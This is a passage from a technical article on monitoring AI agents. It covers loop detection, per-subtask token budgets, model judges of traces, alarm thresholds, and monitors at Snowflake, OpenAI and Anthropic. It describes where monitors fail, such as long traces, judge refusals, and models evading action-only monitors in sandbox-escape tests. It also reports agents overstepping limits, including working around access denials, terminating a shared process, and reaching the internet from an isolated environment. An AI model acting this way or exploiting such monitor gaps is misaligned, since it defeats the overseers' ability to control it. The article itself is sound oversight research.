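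The obvious way to detect a loop is to count repeated actions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats three identical tool calls in a row as a sign that an agent is stuck, and found this pattern in 12.4% of one model's runs.

Coding agents also repeat themselves when they are working normally. In the AgentCgroup recordings of ordinary software tasks, Zheng and colleagues looked for three or more consecutive shell calls that ran the same test command. They found such groups in 28 of 33 tasks with Claude Haiku (85%) and 108 of 111 with GLM (97%). The longest group had 56 calls. Repeated tests took 7.4% of the running time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM.

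If 20 of every 1,000 runs were harmful, an alarm that fired at the third test would flag at least 833 of the 980 harmless ones. Even if it caught every harmful run, only about 2% of the runs it flagged would be harmful. An alarm set to fire above 56 repeats would not have fired on any of these tasks, but a stuck agent could make more than 50 useless calls before it fired.

The testing report's definition of a loop requires identical calls on consecutive turns. Zheng and colleagues' definition covers only shell calls, so an agent could have edited the code between tests with a separate tool, as programmers do when they fix a bug. A counter based on the testing report's stricter definition would probably bring false alarms below 85% to 97%, but it would also stop detecting a loop as soon as one argument changed.

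Harness developers tend to have such counters trigger mild responses. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), five identical calls in a row trigger a reminder to the agent. If the agent wasn't stuck, the reminder only uses a few extra tokens, whereas stopping the agent could lose the whole run.

### Repetition without a change of state

A repeated action is more suspicious when nothing has changed since the last attempt. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts pairs of states and actions. If *k* is a summary of the current state and *a* is the proposed action, its system intervenes when

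*N(k, a) ≥ 2*

meaning that the agent has already taken this action twice in this state. The summary leaves out the conversation history and the step number, which change even in a loop.

Suppose an agent tests a program three times and edits it between tests. Each test runs on different code, so each pair occurs only once and the system does not intervene. If the agent runs the three tests without editing the program, the system intervenes before the third.

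For a coding agent, the state could be a fingerprint of the project's files. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a harness that uses one, along with the agents' shared notes, to keep two counts. The first is of identical replies that changed nothing, and the harness issues a warning at three and ends the run at six. The second is of all turns without a lasting change, whatever the agent wrote. It only triggers a notice every 15 turns, so the agent can spend many turns reading.

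The results of actions can also help reveal a loop. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks for a repeated command that fails the same way, then tells the model to try something else. The check itself follows fixed rules and uses no tokens.

Some legitimate work still looks like a loop. An agent waiting for a remote build may check its status 20 times while no local file changes. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in how coding agents work, exempts commands whose results vary with time, tests rerun for validation and deliberate batch jobs. A monitor would need to recognise these exceptions. It could also miss a real loop, because an agent can change files on every turn without getting closer to its goal.

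### Growth of the context and cost per verified step

The size of the prompt gives an earlier warning in some cases. Let *pₜ* be the number of input tokens in call *t*, and let *Δp = pₜ − pₜ₋₁* be the growth since the previous call. The middle of three settings that Zhang and colleagues tested raises an alarm when

*Δp > 10,000, or Δp > 2,000 and Δp / p₁ > 3*

The second condition catches a prompt that grows quickly relative to its starting size. Zhang and colleagues replayed one recorded attack of each of six types without this rule. Their other limits stopped five of the attacks two to four calls later than with it, after 4 to 15 times as much spending. Slow growth can stay below the threshold, so the rule needs to be used with other limits.

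It raised false alarms on two of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%), both of which started with very short prompts. But the harmless runs averaged only about three turns. A coding agent can add 10,000 tokens in a single step by opening one long log file, so the false-positive rate for coding agents could be much higher.

The number of tokens used per verified step comes closest to measuring waste directly. A verified step is one that something other than the agent has confirmed. If a customer-service agent normally uses 30,000 tokens for each verified step, one that has used 90,000 since the last confirmation deserves attention, whatever calls it made. Confirmation is harder to get for some tasks than others. A program can check whether a booking exists in the database, but half-finished research or debugging may leave nothing for it to check.

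### A budget for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on verified steps. Before a run, a trusted program called the Host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. Every call to a model or tool must pass through the Host's gateway. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change its budget.

Before each model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens from the subtask's account to cover the full request plus the longest reply it will allow. For a 12,000-token request with a 16,000-token reply limit, it reserves 28,000 tokens. If the reply uses only 500, the gateway deducts 12,500 and returns the other 15,500 to the account. If the account holds only 20,000 tokens, the gateway refuses the call, even though the call would probably have fit. Because a call can't use more tokens than the gateway reserves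 for it, total use can't exceed the cap.

Each subtask receives its budget once:

*B = 1.02 · max(Ŷ, q₁)*

Here *q₁* is the quote for the first call and *Ŷ* is an estimate of what a subtask needs. The Host starts from the 95th percentile of demand in harmless training runs, then adjusts it by how far demand in other training runs differed from such an estimate. Retrying, replanning or renaming the subtask does not increase its budget.

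The next subtask unlocks only after the agent has finished the subtasks it depends on. The Host checks this in the application's own records, such as the order database, and doesn't accept a statement from the agent or a tool that the work is complete. The Host then replaces the finished subtask's conversation with a short summary, which slows the growth of the context.

When a subtask runs out of budget or the gateway detects a loop without progress, the Host freezes the subtask. The Host may then try to recover, using a reserve of 10% of the run's total cap. All subtasks share this reserve, nothing refills it, and a run gets at most three recovery attempts. Without these limits, an attacker could cause failures to obtain fresh budget.

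### Results under attack and on harmless tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. The comparison agent had the same division into subtasks but none of the budget controls. These are the results with a Qwen model at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Condition | Average tokens, no budget controls | Average tokens, Bounded Autonomy | Change in task success |
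|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Unwanted text kept in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| False errors that invite retries | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The system was very effective against oversized results but saved only 5.1% against loops. There was little to save, because the loop attack injected at most four errors per task and raised the comparison agent's consumption by just 22%. A loop of hundreds of calls would have tested the budget better.

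On harmless tasks, success stayed at 76% with Qwen and rose from 83% to 86% with a DeepSeek model, while token use changed by less than 2%. Results varied more in individual areas. With Qwen, success on retail tasks fell five points, or about two of 39 tasks. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the controls interrupted harmless runs, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

Under attack, Qwen completed 21% to 31% of tasks without recovery and 55% to 64% with it, depending on the attack. The budgets evidently stopped many runs that could still have succeeded, so an operator who copied the budgets without recovery would lose most of that work.

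The guarantee on total spending also depends on the provider enforcing the reply limit. Khan warns that providers of reasoning models may bill for hidden reasoning tokens that this limit doesn't cover. For those models, an operator also needs the provider's controls on reasoning.

### Comparison with a plain spending cap

The agent without budget controls had no spending cap, so the experiment can't show how much Bounded Autonomy improves on a plain cap. A plain cap is much easier to set up and limits the damage from any cause. But it doesn't detect anything, so the operator learns only that the money has been spent. Zhou and colleagues found that most attacks still succeeded without exceeding tight caps.

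Whether a spending cap holds depends on how it is enforced. In Khan's tests, capping the number of calls let spending exceed a dollar limit by up to 1,395%, because calls differ so much in price. Caps that added up the cost after each call let one call too many through. When several agents drew on one budget at the same time without a lock, they overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent with a properly locked counter.

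Zhang and colleagues propose a method between a plain cap and Bounded Autonomy. Before each model call, their harness checks the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of tool calls and the money spent so far. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the four checks together stopped all of them at each of three settings.

At the middle setting, the fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When Zhang and colleagues tied that limit to context growth, it interrupted none, and the checks still stopped all 41 attacks. The spending cap then stopped seven of the 60 workflows.

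They therefore tested a budget that starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the host verifies milestones. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks under this policy and 13 of 24 under a fixed cap of $0.10, which stopped nine before they finished.

The comparison favours the progress budget because it could spend more. Its sessions cost $0.113 on average, which is above the fixed cap, and nobody tested a fixed cap of $0.16. Such a cap might have let as many tasks finish, but it would also have let an attacked agent spend $0.16 without achieving anything. Caching also affected the result. Under the fixed cap, agents completed four of 12 tasks when they ran first and nine of 12 when they ran second, after the other policy's run had filled the cache. Whether a dollar cap stops a task can therefore depend on what is already cached.

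| | Plain cap | Budget that grows with progress | Budget per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What releases more money | Nothing | Verified milestones | Verified completion of earlier subtasks |
| What happens at the limit | The run stops | The run stops | Up to three recovery attempts from a fixed reserve |
| What the operator must supply | A sum of money | Milestones and a way to check them | Subtasks, training runs and trusted records |

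For open-ended tasks whose steps can't be listed in advance, a generous cap combined with checks for unchanged state and sudden context growth is more practical than either of the more elaborate designs.

The token budget should also include the monitor's own calls. The largest single call in Khan's catalogue, of up to two million tokens, came from a component that used a language model to observe an agent's run. The checks in *Persistent Billable State* avoid this cost because they are simple arithmetic and take a few microseconds. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a cost controller for coding agents, uses a cheap rule to flag possible loops, then calls a model only for those cases to judge whether the agent is stuck. The model receives a short summary of recent actions, without file contents, and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

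## Having a model judge the suspicious cases

Rules and profiles can pick out a suspicious action, but some harm shows only in what the agent writes. A model judge is a language model that reads a trace and decides whether it is harmful. It can compare an action with the user's request and interpret a command, message or script.

This uses tokens and takes time. If the judge checks every action before it runs, the agent has to wait for each verdict. In the main test described below, each call to the judge used about 5,900 tokens. At that rate, judging every action in a run of 300 tool calls would take nearly 1.8 million tokens.

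### Why the judge needs the request

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested judges on agents that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission. A client may allow a scan on one server but forbid the same scan on another. Professional penetration testers labelled 4,897 tool calls and found that 7.7% were out of scope. The researchers then varied how much each judge could read, from a general policy and the proposed call up to the full transcript.

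The judges detected almost none of the violations when they had only the policy and the call. When they also had the request, the best judge, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.66. The reference score for agreement among the experts was 0.78, so some of the judge's errors may be cases that people would also dispute. The best proprietary judge scored 0.60 and cost about three times as much per call.

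Besides costing more, a longer transcript exposes the judge to prompt injection through the tool results.

### Rules first, then the judge

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, reduce the cost by sending only selected actions to the judge. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A set of fixed rules, called the gate, checks each pending action. Some rules look only at the action. Others are sequence rules, such as one that matches when an agent sends data out after reading something sensitive.
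2. If a rule matches, the action waits. The judge receives the task, the most recent records in the trace and a description of the rules that matched.
3. The judge labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict.
4. One malicious verdict, or suspicious verdicts on three different actions, flags the run. The monitor then blocks the pending action, stops the agent and saves the judge's explanation as an incident report.

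The judge reads the agent's own text in full, but the monitor shortens ordinary tool output such as web pages. The judge reads only a fixed number of recent records, so the cost of a call doesn't keep growing as the run gets longer.

In one example, several agents handle security alerts for a company. A phishing email claims to come from a trusted mail server, and the first agent passes this claim on. A later agent then tries to add the sender to the list of approved addresses. Editing that list is part of the agent's job, so a filter that checks each action separately might allow the edit. The judge traces the reason for the edit back to the email and blocks the edit.

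### What the tuning rewards

Zhang and colleagues did not write the final rules by hand. They started with one rule that sent every action that could change something or send information out to the judge, along with general instructions for judging it. A second language model, the optimizer, then studied the monitor's mistakes on 80 recorded runs and proposed new rules and instructions. The monitor adopted a proposal only if it increased

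*J = detection rate − false-positive rate − λ · C / C₀*

Here *C* is the average number of tokens the judge uses per run, and *C₀* is the same figure for the starting version. The weight λ was 0.1, so halving the starting version's token use would raise *J* as much as detecting another 5% of the harmful runs. The starting version detected 47.5% of harmful runs and flagged 5% of harmless ones, which gives *J* = 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the detection rate was 95%, the false-positive rate was 7.5% and token use had fallen by 54%, so *J* was 0.829.

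The formula subtracts the false-positive rate because a judge can appear to detect harm simply by flagging many runs, harmful or not. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small judge saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It could not have detected these faults, because it saw exactly the same input for the original correct runs. Subtracting its flag rate on the correct runs gives zero.

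*J* counts one percentage point of false positives and one point of missed detections equally. This suits a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, but it gives false positives too little weight when almost all runs are harmless.

### Results on new tasks

The main test used recorded runs from *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark in which agents do office work with real tools such as a browser, a file system and a command line. Some tasks contain a malicious request, and in others the agent can cause harm through carelessness. Zhang and colleagues tested 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs on tasks they had not used for tuning, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

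| What the judge checked | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Judge calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the starting rule | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned rules | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens than judging every action and raised half as many false alarms, but it detected seven fewer harmful runs. Which version is better depends on the price of tokens. Without the cost term, *J* would be 0.697 for judging every action and 0.669 for the tuned version. With λ at 0.1 and the starting rule's cost on these runs as *C₀*, *J* is 0.556 for judging every action and 0.626 for the tuned version. The two would be equal at a λ of about 0.03.

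The starting rule sent most actions to the judge but detected only 37.0% of harmful runs. Poor selection can hardly explain such a low rate, so much of the improvement after tuning probably came from better instructions for the judge.

Token counts also overstate the starting rule's savings. It used fewer tokens than judging every action, but more of them were new rather than cached. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, input would have cost almost the same for both. The tuned rules would still have saved about 69%.

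The false-positive rate is much less certain than it appears in the table. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the tuned version flagged eight of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), up from four before tuning. Most of the tasks in this set had also appeared in the tuning runs, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain the higher rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to harmless runs that were repeatedly judged suspicious. Across both sets, the monitor flagged 12 of 101 harmless runs (about 12%).

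The test also left out the hardest cases. Each recorded run had two labels, one from a program that checked the final state of the system and one from a language model that read the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which the labels agreed, and excluded those in which the agent had attempted something harmful without completing it. Performance would probably be worse if ambiguous runs were included.

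They also simulated two multi-agent systems, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. The monitor flagged every attack and no harmless run, and it used 82% fewer tokens in one system and 86% fewer in the other than judging every action. But the gate almost never selected an action in the harmless runs, which contained few legitimate uses of sensitive operations. It would send far more actions to the judge when monitoring an agent that administers servers.

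### The runs that only full judging caught

Judging every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned version missed, while the tuned version caught three that full judging missed. In five of the ten, no rule had selected the decisive action. These actions were a software upgrade, a call made through Python, a final report and two clicks in a browser. The benchmark recorded the clicks by element number, so the gate had no information about which button the agent had pressed. Logging the button's label would fix this.

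In the other five runs, the judge did see the relevant actions but gave verdicts that were too mild, or too few suspicious ones to reach three. The way the monitor combines verdicts therefore matters as much as the selection of actions. Zhang and colleagues tested two changes to it:

| | Every action: detected | Every action: false positives | Tuned rules: detected | Tuned rules: false positives |
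|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original method | 81.5% | 11.8% | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Suspicious verdicts don't add up | 61.7% | 7.4% | 63.0% | 4.4% |
| Refusals don't count as alarms | At least 64.2% | At least 8.8% | At least 55.6% | At least 4.4% |

Without the rule about three suspicious verdicts, the tuned version detected slightly more than full judging did, so full judging's whole advantage in detection came from collecting more verdicts per run. On the validation set, however, the rule gave the tuned version five more false alarms and only two more correct ones.

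A fixed threshold of three suspicious verdicts would cause more false alarms on long runs. If the judge independently called 2% of harmless actions suspicious, a harmless run with eight judged actions would have a 0.04% chance of reaching three such verdicts, while a run with 200 would have a 76% chance. A monitor for long tasks could count suspicious verdicts within a limited stretch of the run, or require more of them as the run continues.

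### When the judge refuses to answer

Model providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also screen requests for harmful content. A trace of an attack contains such content, so the judge may refuse to examine the runs it is meant to detect. In the tuned version, the provider rejected 15 of 347 requests, and 14 of the 15 affected runs were harmful.

Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm, and 14 of the tuned version's 59 detections depended entirely on a refusal. Without those 14, the detection rate would have been 55.6% or higher, since the monitor stopped judging a run after a refusal and might otherwise have judged it malicious later.

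Treating a refusal as an alarm worked well in this test, but it makes the detection rate depend on the provider's safeguards, which can change without notice. It may also work badly for agents that do legitimate security work, because their harmless traces contain many of the same words as malicious ones. In one case, the provider refused because a task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently". Giving the judge neutral instructions didn't help, but removing that word did. An operator should record refusals separately from verdicts and send the refused cases to a person or a different model.

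### Showing the judge what happened on the machine

*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, combined a judge with system events. Its monitor pauses any process that attempts a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or connecting to a host. Fixed rules settle the simple cases, and a cache settles operations that the judge has already approved. For the rest, the judge reads a summary of the task and the chain of processes that led to the operation.

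In 60 attack scenarios, the monitor handled 4,990 events. Rules settled 56% of them, the cache 14% and the judge the remaining 30%. That still meant 2.8 judge calls per tool call.

Averaged over four models, AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6% of tests, against 29.2% when the judge saw the tool calls without the system events. System events can show what a tool call did. For example, when an agent clicks on the screen, the tool call contains only coordinates, while the system events can show that the click started a browser.

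The success rate also depended on the judge. It was 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo, both of which are now old models. Hu and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 10.8% and attribute most of these errors to blocked software installations. However, in their table of definitions, they define false positives as the opposite error, harmful operations that got through. Every scenario contained an attack, so under either definition the figure does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless runs.

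### Why long runs confuse a judge

A judge given the whole trace may not use all of it. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent that reads a user's emails and pays back the user's friends. They built pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule, for instance by paying the wrong person. They lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding irrelevant searches of emails and files. A judge then read each run in one pass and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5.

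The measure was the suspicion gap, the average rating of harmful runs minus that of harmless ones, which is large and positive when a judge separates them well. According to the paper's summary, standard judges rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones beyond 30,000 tokens. In the detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrinks to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Either way, the ratings no longer helped find the harmful runs, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most of the harmless ones.

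Yang and colleagues fixed this by splitting the work between two models. The first reads the whole run and writes a ledger, a short list of the relevant facts. The second reads only the ledger and gives the rating. For example, if the user has allowed payments only for a resort, the ledger lists that limit and the category of each payment, so the second model can compare them without searching through 50,000 tokens. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation.

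The comparison gives the ledger an advantage, because the researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each type of violation while the standard judge had only a general prompt. An operator rarely knows in advance which violation to look for. The ledger doesn't save tokens, since a model still has to read the whole run. Its neutral wording prevented refusals, which affected 80% to 100% of Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts to judge one type of violation. But the wording also sometimes hid the harmful pattern in the payments.

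Other studies suggest that the effect of length varies between judges. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest runs, judges lost more accuracy in locating the first error than in rating individual steps, which matters when a monitor has to stop a run early.

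A model judge can also miss harm that is spread over several steps. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that checks a restaurant-ordering agent in real use. The judge found well under a quarter of the problems that human reviewers had confirmed, and its detection rate fell steadily as problems spanned more turns. These problems were service faults rather than attacks, but an attack made of ordinary steps is also spread out in this way.

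By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same share of actions regardless of session length. This is some evidence that the classifier doesn't become overcautious in longer sessions. It doesn't show that the classifier stays accurate, because the classifier could block the same share of actions but pick the wrong ones.

### Reading a long run in parts

A monitor can also divide the trace into windows and have the model judge each separately, rather than judging the whole trace in a single pass. Each window is short enough for the judge to read carefully, but false alarms add up, as they do when a classifier checks each action. If each harmless window has a 3% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, five such windows have a 14% chance of at least one. The judge also can't connect an agent reading a password in one window with an upload in a later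 one unless it receives a record of the first event along with the later window.

The monitor by Zhang and colleagues uses a window of recent records but partly avoids this problem, because its sequence rules search the whole preceding trace and the judge receives a list of the rules that matched. Giving the judge the earlier record as well would help, since the details may lie outside its window.

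Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, reorganise the trace before the judge reads it. A program groups each user request with the actions and results that followed, sorts these groups by task and links every item to its place in the original trace. This step takes little compute because the program makes no model calls. The researchers tested this method on real coding sessions, where a judge had to identify a decision by the agent that the user later objected to. Scores on this task rose for seven of eight models, and the average rose from 0.42 to 0.47.

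This gain is much smaller than the ledger's, but the task was more realistic because the judge did not know what kind of decision to look for. Neither study tested attacks on a computer system. When a run is too long for the judge to read in one pass, a reasonable design would keep a ledger of sensitive files, destinations and approvals throughout the run and give it to the judge with the latest window. Links to the original records would let the judge check the ledger's entries.

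### Judges that see only actions

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. When the monitor saw only their actions, recent models told to escape a simulated sandbox evaded it more often than earlier models did, according to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

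A judge that reads only actions should therefore not be the only safeguard against an agent causing serious harm. The judge can also read the agent's reasoning when it is available, although that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. System events and permission limits provide protection that doesn't depend on the judge's interpretation.

Like a baseline, a judge needs retesting whenever the agent's model changes. The OpenAgentSafety runs came from Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, all much less capable than current agents. A judge that detected 72.8% of their harmful runs may detect a smaller share of a newer model's.

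## Setting the alarm threshold and the response

After assessing a run with a rule, a profile or a model judge, the operator has to decide how much evidence should raise an alarm and what should then happen to the agent. A low threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how rare harmful runs are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Why most alarms are false

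*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Healthy people are so numerous that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common the condition is.

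The same calculation applies to a monitor. If *π* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

*precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)*

When harm is rare, *πd* is tiny and *1 − π* is close to 1, so precision depends mainly on *f*.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. The first row below uses the detection rate (72.8%) and false-positive rate (5.9%) that Zhang and colleagues measured for their tuned judge on office tasks. Each later row changes one assumption.

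| Assumption | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rates as measured | 73 | 5,894 | 1.2% |
| Perfect detection | 100 | 5,894 | 1.7% |
| Half the false-positive rate | 73 | 2,947 | 2.4% |
| Ten times as many harmful runs | 728 | 5,841 | 11.1% |
| False-positive rate of 0.07% | 73 | 70 | 51.0% |

At the measured rates, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would work for almost 14 hours for each harmful run found. Detecting every harmful run would barely reduce that time. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, roughly 81 times lower than the measured rate, for an alarm to be as likely true as false.

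Axelsson reached a similar result for a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless events for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson therefore recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions a defender expects, not with the number of harmless events.

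He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, even the last row of the table would be barely acceptable.

### Small errors over a long run

A monitor that judges each action needs an even lower error rate. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will flag 9.5% of harmless runs with 100 actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). To keep the rate per run at 0.07%, it could flag only about seven harmless actions in a million. Errors probably cluster, though, because an agent doing unusual but legitimate work may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. The formula then overestimates the share of runs flagged.

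The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows how much the threshold matters. Anthropic built it in two stages. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, checks each action, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. The last column of the table below assumes independent errors.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Harmless 100-action runs with a false block |
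|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 33% |

The filter alone would interrupt almost every long run. Adding the second stage makes the classifier usable, but it then misses more overreaching actions than the filter alone does.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Axelsson points out that a defender can reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds, so a useful detector's curve has to lie above that line.

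A team with more alarms than it can read would do better to raise the threshold or read the alarms with the strongest evidence first than to pick alarms at random. If it read 200 randomly chosen alarms from the 5,967 in the first row of the earlier table, it would find two or three harmful runs, because random selection leaves precision at 1.2%.

### 610 flagged sessions at Snowflake

In October 2026, Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, published a review of 610 internal sessions flagged by its detector. The detector looked for people misusing agents for cyberattacks, but some of the confirmed cases involved agents that had exceeded their instructions.

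| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if every unresolved case was harmful. Most flagged sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as reviewing the company's defences, troubleshooting, checking permissions and analysing system measurements.

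To tell the cases apart, the reviewers read the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome. They needed to know who had set the objective, whether the agent had stayed within its permitted scope and whether anything consequential had happened. A permission check might be part of an assigned security review or the start of a break-in, and the reviewers could not tell which from the command alone. Snowflake also found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for this context, so raising a confidence threshold might have removed true alarms along with the false ones.

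The reviewers read only flagged sessions, so the review does not measure missed cases or the false-positive rate. Snowflake warns against treating the figures as production accuracy, partly because its review criteria were conservative.

A later version of Snowflake's post leaves out these figures and describes a two-stage detector. The first stage screens every trajectory, and the second reassesses the flagged ones with added context, such as the user's role and authorised scope. In a trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the first stage flagged activity by every participant, but the second raised no alerts because the work was authorised. The trial shows that context can remove false alarms, but it does not show that the detector would catch a tester who exceeded the authorised scope.

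In another trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One alarm was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by development work that resembled network scanning. One correct alarm in three is much better than 3.4%, but this trial counted people instead of sessions, and three cases are too few for a reliable rate.

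Snowflake now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day, which a small team could read.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised far fewer serious alarms, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, within 30 minutes of its end. It labelled suspicious cases by category and severity, and people reviewed those cases.

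Over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, which is roughly seven a day and at most about one in 20,000 trajectories. Many of these came from OpenAI's tests.

The share of harmless trajectories that triggered these alerts was therefore far below 0.07%. But a monitor that misses nearly all misbehaviour can also have a low alert rate, and OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real use. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, although employees can report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly in a test with agents that sabotaged code, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real monitoring in several respects.

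OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. But the outside researchers who examined its monitoring in July estimated much lower coverage of internal agent activity as a whole.

Reviewing an alarm can be useful even when there is nothing left to stop. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of the developer's prompt had encouraged these attempts. It changed the wording, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

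By October, OpenAI had expanded the system to four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Small classifiers first examine the model's internal activity. A model then reviews suspicious conversations, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the conversation with network logs and system records. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically.

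In September, this system detected a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is fast for an investigation but too slow to stop an agent from uploading a password, which takes seconds.

### Matching the response to the damage

A response is worth its cost when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption it is likely to cause. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is true, *D* the damage a response would prevent and *C* the cost of applying it to a harmless run, the operator should act when

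*pD > (1 − p)C*

At a precision of 1.2%, *D* has to be at least 81 times *C*. If killing a harmless run wastes $20 of work, killing every flagged run is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about $1,620 of damage per harmful run. If half the flagged runs were harmful, $20 would be enough. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for responses that cause little disruption and a higher one for those that cause more.

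| Response | When it suits | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Weak evidence and little damage at stake | Storage and some later reading |
| Ask the user | Doubt about what the user permitted | An interruption, and less attention to later questions |
| Pause before the next action | Possible serious damage, with a reviewer available | Waiting time |
| Block one action | An irreversible or forbidden action | A retry or a different approach |
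| Freeze all processes | Damage that may already be under way | All work stops, and memory stays occupied |
| Kill the run | Strong evidence of continuing damage | Lost work and context |
| Roll back changes | Harmful changes to files or settings | Loss of legitimate changes made since the last checkpoint |

Auto mode combines several of these. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in one session, the harness hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is available. The agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. If errors are independent, a harmless run with 200 checked actions has on average fewer than one false block, so 20 blocks would be strong evidence of a problem.

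Asking the user works best when the doubt is about permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history. A short question would have settled the matter, though asking would not help against a malicious user.

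Some damage needs more than one response. An operator who kills an agent also has to delete any job it has scheduled, because the job can still run after the agent stops. Rolling back the agent's files does not recall a password it has uploaded, so the operator also has to change the password.

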